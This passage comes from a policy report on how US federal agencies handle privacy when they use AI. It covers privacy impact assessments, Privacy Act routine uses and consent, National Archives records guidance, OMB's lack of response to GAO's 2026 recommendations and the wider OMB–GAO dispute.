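- finish it before the system is in place
- give enough detail for the public to understand the system and its risks
- disclose and assess the risks of technology and data from third parties

Only the last two would change much about what a PIA contains, because the first two are about getting agencies to follow existing law. EPIC's most striking example is an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) programme that monitors immigrants outside detention. ICE ran the programme, which used ankle monitors and facial recognition apps, for nearly 20 years without its own PIA, arguing that the PIA for an existing database covered it. An agency could make the same argument about a model that it adds to an old claims system.

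EPIC campaigns on this subject and chose examples that support its case, several of them from its own lawsuits. But it also cites a GAO survey in which only six of 24 agencies said they always began PIAs early enough to affect a system's design. New questions about AI will achieve little if agencies answer them after building the model.

EPIC wanted OMB to state that an agency can't switch on a system that has no PIA. This rule could delay useful projects at agencies with too few privacy staff. However, the law already requires the PIA to come first, and OMB is the most practical enforcer because outsiders can rarely enforce that requirement. EPIC says courts have generally ruled that it lacks standing to force an agency to write a PIA.

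Other proposals concerned what PIAs should contain. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) asked OMB to widen the range of data that PIAs cover, because AI can infer personal information from data that don't contain it. It also wanted a single, coherent system of assessments that people could find easily. EPIC lawyer Jake Wiener complained that PIAs are "notoriously bad about identifying in sufficient detail the datasets the systems operate on" (EPIC's *NextGov*, 2024). This weakness would be especially serious in a PIA for AI, because readers need to know what data the model was trained on.

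In November 2024, OMB had no plan yet for new guidance. Its officials told GAO that they first wanted to do more research, talk further with agencies and consider all the feedback. OMB had given GAO no update by January 2026. The Federal Privacy Council's list of OMB guidance, which runs to November 2025, includes no document issued after Circular A-130 that is devoted to privacy impact assessments.

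The delay is hard to justify because OMB could make the most useful changes in a few pages. It could keep the seven subjects and add the AI questions from the disability example. It could also let agencies write one description of a system's data for both the PIA and the AI impact assessment, then publish that description.

### How can a routine use let an agency reuse records for AI?

Under the Privacy Act, an agency needs a person's consent to send their records to an outside company to train a model, unless an exception applies. A broadly worded routine use may provide one. Suppose the public notice for the disability files allows disclosure "to contractors, as necessary, to improve the administration of benefits". People who read it years ago might have pictured a firm that scans paper forms. The agency could now argue that the same words let it send their medical files to an AI company.

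The new use must still be compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the records. Training a model to sort disability claims probably meets that test, since claimants supplied their records to have their claims processed. The argument is weaker for a model that detects fraud in a different programme, and weaker still for one that helps locate people for deportation.

A routine use also affects what an agency must include about consent in its PIA. Under M-03-22, the agency must describe people's opportunities to consent to particular uses, "other than required or authorized uses". Once a routine use authorises AI training, the agency doesn't have to offer people a choice about it, or describe one in the PIA. The agency may not need a routine use if its own staff train the model, because of the need-to-know exception.

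If a routine use covers AI training, OMB could require the agency to say so in the text of that routine use, name the kind of recipient and state whether the recipient may keep the model. In Circular A-130, OMB already recommends that agencies use personal information only for purposes that they have explained and that are compatible with the original purpose, or that the law otherwise authorises. But this is a principle for agencies to apply, and OMB states that such principles "are not OMB requirements".

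The Privacy Act lets an agency exempt a whole system of records, such as a set of background investigations of applicants for federal jobs, from duties like letting people see and correct their files. To do so, the agency must issue a rule that explains why.

The consent rule for disclosures still applies under these exemptions, so unlike a routine use, they don't allow more organisations, such as AI companies, to receive a record. But they can stop people from seeing their own records. If a model scores people using records in an exempt system, those people may be unable to check whether the records are right.

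### Does consent mean much when a benefit depends on it?

GAO recommended that OMB help agencies ensure that people who interact with AI "understand what they are consenting to", but people can consent only if they have a choice. Someone who can't work and needs disability payments can't realistically refuse to hand over medical records, however well the agency explains its software, so a box marked "I agree" would mainly protect the agency.

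Consent means more for uses of personal data that the agency doesn't need to decide a claim. The agency could process the claim normally and ask separately whether it may use the file to train a model. The answer counts only if refusing doesn't delay or weaken the claim and the agency can act on a refusal, which is much easier before training than after.

GAO's experts suggested technology that labels data with each person's consent, so that software can check the label before any new use. This would suit the disability files well. The agency could exclude anyone who refused when assembling the training set, and record the choice for later projects.

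One drawback of letting people refuse is that those who refuse may differ from those who agree. If claimants with mental illnesses opted out more often, the model might sort their claims less accurately. The agency could test for this and, if the errors were serious, stop using the model for that group. Alternatively, Congress could explicitly authorise the training and set limits on it. That would be more honest than asking for consent and then relying on a routine use when people say no.

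For uses that people can't refuse, agencies should concentrate on clear notice and a way to challenge mistakes. M-03-22 already requires a short statement when an agency collects Privacy Act information online. It must give the agency's legal authority, the purpose and use of the information, whether people have to provide it and what happens if they don't. The disability agency could add:

*We use a computer model to decide which claims to review first. It reads your medical records. A member of staff decides your claim. You can ask us to check how we sorted it.*

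Most people will never read a PIA, but they might read four sentences on a form. The agency could test the wording by asking claimants to explain it back. OMB recommends usability tests and public meetings for gathering feedback on high-impact AI, and agencies could use the same methods for PIAs. This would also help because, according to GAO's experts, agencies don't know what kind of public engagement a PIA for AI requires.

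### What rules should apply to AI that agencies build themselves?

GAO found that OMB has no clear privacy rules for AI that agencies develop internally, though existing requirements cover part of this gap. The duty to write a privacy impact assessment (PIA) covers systems that agencies build as well as those they buy. In Circular A-130, OMB also says that the senior agency official for privacy should start reviewing risks at the earliest stages of any plan that involves personal information. But OMB has no detailed terms for internally developed AI like those it sets for AI purchases in M-25-22.

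The most urgent rule to change is M-25-21's requirement that agencies share custom-built AI code, including models and their weights, across the government when the AI is in active use. Where practicable, agencies must also publish the code as open source. They may withhold it if sharing would create "an identifiable risk" to individual privacy, among other reasons. An agency that hasn't tested its disability model for leaks may not have identified any risk, so it could release a model that has memorised medical records. OMB should have agencies treat a model trained on personal information as if it contained that information until tests give good reason to think otherwise.

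A second rule should deal with conflicts of interest. Under M-03-22, the chief information officer can approve a PIA unless that officer bought the system or conducted the assessment, but OMB doesn't exclude an officer whose own staff built the system. For internal AI, a privacy official outside the development team should approve the PIA. At agencies where the chief information officer is also the senior privacy official, someone else would have to sign.

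Internal teams also need a written limit on reuse. A contract can restrict what a vendor does with agency data, but an agency's own developers have no such contract. The PIA could set this limit by naming the approved purpose of each training set and requiring a new review before anyone uses the data for another model.

### How much do AI strategies reveal about privacy?

The AI strategies that large agencies had to publish by September 2025 are a poor substitute for privacy impact assessments. OMB requires each strategy to cover plans in seven areas, and only one of them mentions privacy, as part of managing AI's risks. An agency could meet the requirement with a general promise to follow privacy law. It may also leave out anything it could withhold under the Freedom of Information Act.

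GAO cites the Social Security Administration and the Department of Homeland Security as examples of agencies that have published AI strategies, but it doesn't assess what those strategies disclose about privacy. It observes that strategies may describe an agency's general approach, while privacy impact assessments (PIAs) explain the risks of particular systems. A strategy would be more useful to the public if it linked to the PIA for every AI system it mentioned and listed the systems without one.

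### Will there be records for anyone to check?

A privacy impact assessment describes how an AI system should work, but a claimant, court or auditor needs records to find out what the system did in a particular case. In its August 2026 *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, the National Archives told agencies which AI materials they must keep. It said that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. Whether something is a record depends on circumstances such as whether staff relied on it for a decision, shared it or saved it in an agency system. There is no "one size fits all" approach, according to Graham (2026), in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*.

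| Likely to be federal records | Likely not to be |
|---|---|
| Prompts saved in an agency system and used for official purposes | Prompts and results kept only for an employee's convenience |
| AI output saved in an agency system and used for official business | Rough notes and early drafts that nobody circulated |
| AI meeting summaries that staff circulate | Material that merely remains on an outside chatbot service |
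| Copies of agency records used to train AI | |
| Models and code written by or for the agency | |

The entry on training copies could help investigators scrutinize the disability model later. If the agency has to keep those files for a set period, investigators can check what the model learned from, and the agency has the data it needs to retrain the model. But the agency must also protect a second copy of 200,000 medical files, and can't simply delete them when the project ends.

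Everyday chatbot use is a bigger concern. Suppose an employee asks a chatbot to summarise a claimant's medical history, reads the answer on screen and rejects the claim. The employee's reliance on the summary suggests that it is a record, but the National Archives' examples of likely records are mostly materials that someone has saved or circulated, and the employee did neither. If the summary contained an invented detail, the claimant might never be able to prove it. *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* (Ramzanali and Mullins, 2026) argues that agencies shield their decisions from oversight when they don't create records of their AI use.

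Keeping every prompt would cause a different privacy problem by creating a large new store of sensitive information. Agencies could instead save the prompt and answer in the case file whenever AI contributes to a decision about a person, keep them as long as the rest of the file, and delete most other prompts quickly. This approach is compatible with the National Archives' requirement that agencies' records policies protect the rights of people affected by government action and allow proper scrutiny by Congress.

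The National Archives also states that its memo sets no privacy policy. The Federal Records Act and the Privacy Act define a "record" differently, so the Privacy Act could still cover a saved prompt that the Federal Records Act allows an agency to discard, for as long as the agency holds it. OMB would have to explain how the two laws apply together to AI, and its instructions on privacy impact assessments would be a sensible place to do so.

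## What has OMB done since, and what could make it act?

By late July 2026, four months after GAO published its report, OMB had not responded to either recommendation, and no public sign of a response has appeared since. Congress can make OMB act, though GAO can't. OMB could also do much of what GAO asked through existing councils of agency officials, without a new memorandum.

### What has OMB issued since March 2026?

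In late April, GAO's website listed both recommendations as open. On 28 July, GAO's Marisol Cruz Cain told MeriTalk, "We have heard absolutely nothing from OMB." She knew OMB was working on AI guidance, but not whether it would include anything GAO had recommended.

OMB's list of memoranda in early July included six issued after GAO's report. They cover IT contracts, civil penalties, the purchase of commercial products, the reopening of the Department of Homeland Security, security logs, and encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. None revises M-25-21 or gives agencies new instructions on privacy impact assessments (PIAs).

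OMB issued M-26-10, its memorandum on IT contracts, five days after GAO's report. In the memorandum, *Reinforcing Transparency, Accountability, and Oversight of Federal Technology*, OMB's director, Vought (2026), told chief information officers at the large civilian agencies to report to OMB every month on the IT contracts they had personally approved and the contracts their deputies had approved for online services to the public. All agencies must also ask their vendors for data on prices and usage. OMB wanted to cut waste, and the memorandum doesn't mention AI or privacy.

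M-26-10 shows that OMB can collect information quickly. The first reports were due on 10 May, less than six weeks after the memorandum. OMB could have used them to ask which contracts involved both AI and personal data, and whether each system had a privacy impact assessment. The reporting was due to end in October unless OMB extended it.

A change of staff may have slowed OMB's work on AI. Greg Barbaccia, who presented the 2025 AI memoranda to the public, was due to leave at the end of August (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Greg Barbaccia to leave federal CIO role at end of August*). An OMB spokesperson described him as both federal chief information officer and chief AI officer.

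The General Services Administration (GSA) wrote contract language for AI purchases that was due to take effect on 19 October and included some changes industry groups had requested, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reported that companies and other groups that commented on the draft were relieved to have the clause but still worried about how it would work in practice. A contract clause can control what a vendor does with data, but not how an agency writes a PIA or tests a model that its own staff built.

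### What does OMB have to tell Congress?

The Congressional Research Service's *GAO and Inspector General Recommendations to Agencies* calls a GAO recommendation "a formal suggestion". An agency may reject it, but section 720 of title 31 of the US Code requires the head of the agency to state in writing what the agency has done or plans to do about it. The statement goes to GAO, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, the House Oversight Committee and any other committee with jurisdiction.

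The agency must send it "before the 181st day after the date of the report". The report is dated 26 March 2026, so the last day was 22 September. OMB had eight weeks left when Cruz Cain complained of its silence. Neither OMB nor GAO appears to have announced whether OMB met the deadline. OMB must also send a statement to the Appropriations Committees of both houses with its next budget request, which normally reaches Congress early in the year.

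This duty is weak because the law sets no penalty for missing the deadline, and OMB could comply by writing that it plans to do nothing. Even that statement would be useful, because GAO and Congress would know OMB's position and could argue with its reasons.

A second reporting law probably doesn't cover OMB. Congress' *Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act* (2019) requires agencies to list outstanding GAO recommendations in the budget papers they send to Congress each year. But the act defines "agency" by reference to the law on inspectors general, and OMB has no inspector general. OMB does, however, write the rules that other agencies follow for handling audit recommendations. When OMB (2024) revised those rules in the last months of the Biden administration, it called resolving such recommendations "a top priority".

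GAO (2026) counted 1,833 new recommendations in fiscal year 2025 alone, so following up takes a lot of work. In most recent years, GAO has reported that agencies carried out about three quarters of its recommendations within four years, so it is normal for a recommendation to stay open for months or even years.

Despite OMB's silence, its record gives some reason to expect it to act. By July 2025, OMB and other agencies had carried out most of the recommendations GAO had made since 2012 on a law about managing government performance. OMB's record on privacy is worse. It accepted GAO's 2022 recommendations on PIAs, but by March 2024 it had not shown that it had acted on them. If OMB agreed with GAO now, that would be a good sign but wouldn't guarantee new guidance.

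### Is the silence part of a wider dispute?

OMB hasn't explained why it didn't respond to the privacy audit. But it has been in open conflict with GAO since 2025, mainly over impoundment, the withholding of money that Congress has told the executive branch to spend. GAO investigates suspected cases under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974.

On 22 May 2025, GAO found that the administration had broken that act by blocking money from a $5 billion electric vehicle charger programme. Vought dismissed this and similar findings as "non-events with no consequence", according to Michigan Public's *The White House rejects a watchdog finding that it's breaking the law* (2025). Eight days later, OMB's general counsel, Paoletta (2025), wrote to GAO denying any violation and setting limits on OMB's future cooperation. Government Executive (2025) traced the feud to President Trump's first term.

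Paoletta's letter is the fullest statement of OMB's side. It makes four main complaints:

- OMB has just under 500 staff, and GAO had about 50 inquiries open that involved it. GAO has almost seven times as many employees.
- GAO examines programmes while agencies are still carrying them out, although the law tells it to evaluate results.
- GAO asks for internal documents about decisions that OMB has not yet made.
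- GAO's recommendations often replace the President's policy views with its own, and GAO keeps them open for years when the executive branch disagrees.

Paoletta concluded that OMB would keep cooperating, but only in ways that did not "unduly impede" its work on the President's agenda.

Some of these complaints could apply to the privacy audit. GAO rated the AI memoranda in January 2026, three months before agencies had to apply the minimum practices to high-impact AI. It also asked whether OMB planned to specify types of privacy risk, and OMB could call such plans internal. But most of the audit compared published documents with a published list, and an official could have read the table of ten ratings and pointed out any mistakes in a few hours. The complaint about policy views is even weaker, because GAO asked for examples and shared information, and left the content of any rules to OMB.

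The conflict grew after the letter. In September 2025, Vought said that GAO "shouldn't exist", according to a critical article by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. In March 2026, the month of GAO's privacy report, Vought revised OMB's guidance on internal controls, the checks that agencies use to prevent fraud and error. He wrote that earlier versions had deferred too much to "external entities whose views are not binding on the Executive Branch", and named GAO, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Vought takes aim at GAO in new guidance* (2026). The revision made GAO's standards a reference that agencies don't have to follow, MeriTalk reported.

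OMB's position on internal controls is open to challenge because a 1982 law has the head of GAO set the standards for them. But OMB is right that the privacy recommendations aren't binding. According to Brookings, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel has long told agencies that GAO's legal opinions are only advisory.

In the past, agencies often asked for those opinions anyway. Over 12 years, they requested 52 of the 126 GAO decisions on spending law that Brookings studied. *GAO data reveal the decline of ordinary appropriations law* (Pasachoff, Glass and colleagues, 2026) found that agencies had requested none in President Trump's second term by July 2026. This suggests that contact between GAO and the executive branch has declined in areas well beyond privacy.

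OMB's silence on AI privacy fits this pattern, but that doesn't prove the cause. After the administration changed, OMB gave GAO no further updates on its plans for privacy impact assessments. The reason may be the dispute, the new administration's rewriting of AI policy, or more urgent work in a small office.

### Would agencies cooperate with a privacy audit?

GAO would have to audit the agencies themselves to learn whether they protect personal data when they use AI. An audit of a related subject shows how hard auditing agencies has become.

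From March 2025 to September 2026, GAO examined what data Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) staff could access at six agencies, and whether they followed security rules. It published the results on 29 September as *DOGE* (2026). Four agencies reported that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems, which held data including personally identifiable information. GAO could not determine how much access the teams had. The table uses details from FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026).

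| Agency | What it told GAO | Why it withheld the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Levels of access to eight systems; a few training records | Lawsuits or the nature of the information; "undue burden" |
| Department of Education | Two of six team members had access, level not given | Lawsuits or the nature of the information |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Two team members took privacy and security training | Lawsuits or the nature of the information |
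| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | Which systems the team could use, but nothing on security rules | GAO lacked authority for the audit |
| Small Business Administration | Nothing | No reply |
| Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) | Nothing | No reply |

NOAA's general counsel argued that GAO can't audit an agency at the request of a committee's ranking member. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a second agency also challenged GAO's authority. NOAA's argument has some basis in the law's text on govinfo, which provides for evaluations when a committee requests them, because a ranking member leads only the committee's minority. But GAO can also start an evaluation on its own authority, as it did for the AI privacy report, and NOAA's objection would not apply to a follow-up started that way.

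The other reasons are also open to question. GAO replied that it had routinely obtained this kind of information in earlier cybersecurity audits and kept it confidential. A lawsuit may justify care in how an agency shares a document, but GAO says a lawsuit doesn't reduce its legal right to see the document. Another part of the law requires agencies to give GAO the information it needs about their activities. If GAO formally requests a record in writing, the agency's head has 20 days to describe what the agency is withholding and explain why.

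VA's refusal to engage with the audit matters most for AI, because VA reported almost half of the government's high-impact AI uses in 2025. If VA ignored a similar audit of AI, GAO could say little about those uses.

Even when GAO gets access, agencies may be slow to fix what it finds. In April 2026 GAO reported that the Treasury bureau that makes federal payments had given DOGE staff broad access to three systems without fully applying its security and privacy controls. As a result, one staff member had failed to secure information properly. GAO made six recommendations. The bureau agreed with three and took no position on the others, and by September it had carried out none of the six.

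### What could Congress do?

GAO addressed its privacy report to Senators Maria Cantwell, Martin Heinrich and Ron Wyden, and to Representatives Frank Pallone, Robert Garcia and Lori Trahan. All six are Democrats and were in the minority when GAO published it. They could write to OMB and propose bills, but they couldn't schedule a hearing or issue a subpoena on their own.

As the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, Garcia is in the best position to take a simple first step. He could ask for the statement that OMB had to send the committee by 22 September, then publish it. If OMB didn't send one, he could ask why.

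Two of the six have worked on broader reform. Trahan's February 2026 report, a plan for legislation, sets out ten ways to strengthen the Privacy Act, according to New America's *Rep. Trahan Publishes Blueprint for Updating the Privacy Act, Reflecting OTI's Recommendations* (2026). New America, a think tank whose technology institute advised Trahan, says the proposals include wider use of privacy-enhancing technologies, one of the subjects GAO found missing from OMB's guidance. Wyden introduced a bill to modernise the act in 2025, but Congress has not passed it. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

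The United States still had no general privacy law in July. Such a law might only partly address this problem, because general privacy bills usually regulate companies. It could limit what AI vendors do with personal data, but an agency's use of its own files would still depend mainly on the Privacy Act and OMB.

A short bill would be more useful. Congress could order OMB to issue instructions for PIAs on AI systems by a fixed date, much as it ordered staff training in the AI Training Act. A bill limited to PIAs would avoid the harder arguments over routine use, consent and the right to sue, which a full revision of the Privacy Act would have to settle.

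Congress could also use OMB's own budget to press it to act. The Appropriations Committees could ask for a deadline in the report that accompanies a spending bill, or put a binding condition in the bill itself. Vought appeared before the House subcommittee that handles OMB's funding on 30 June 2026, and Democrats questioned him closely. *Vought Claims OMB Won't Try to Force Congress to Approve More Rescissions* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) focuses on the dispute over whether OMB would try to cancel more spending. AI privacy competes for legislators' attention with disputes over far larger sums. Legislators will have another opportunity when OMB submits its next budget request and owes the committees its statement on GAO's recommendations.

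### What could happen without a new memorandum?

GAO gave OMB an easier way to meet its second recommendation, by helping agencies share information through the Chief AI Officer Council or the Federal Privacy Council. An agency that has worked out how to test a model on medical files could share its method, and a privacy office could circulate a good PIA for a chatbot as a template. OMB had not told GAO of any such plan by late July. Agencies may already be sharing some of this privately. If so, OMB could satisfy part of the recommendation by telling GAO about it.

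The government already uses its councils' shared website to spread OMB policy. The day after OMB issued M-26-10, the site carried *Cutting the Waste*, a plain-language article explaining the new rules on IT contracts. A similar article could list the ten privacy risks that GAO's experts identified, with an example of each from a federal agency. If OMB's director endorsed the list, it would largely meet the recommendation for examples.

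The Office of the National Cyber Director, another White House office, could also act. In March 2026 it published a national cybersecurity strategy that discusses AI at length. Cruz Cain said in July that GAO was waiting for the strategy's implementation plan and hoped it would include more about privacy. Such a plan could help with access controls and data storage, but cybersecurity doesn't usually cover consent or public notice.

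Agencies can ignore a council's advice. That matters less for examples, templates and test methods, which are useful to any privacy official who wants them. But an agency that doesn't want to delay a new system for a PIA, or to test a model before sharing it, is unlikely to change its mind because of an article on a website. OMB would have to require these steps and check that agencies take them.
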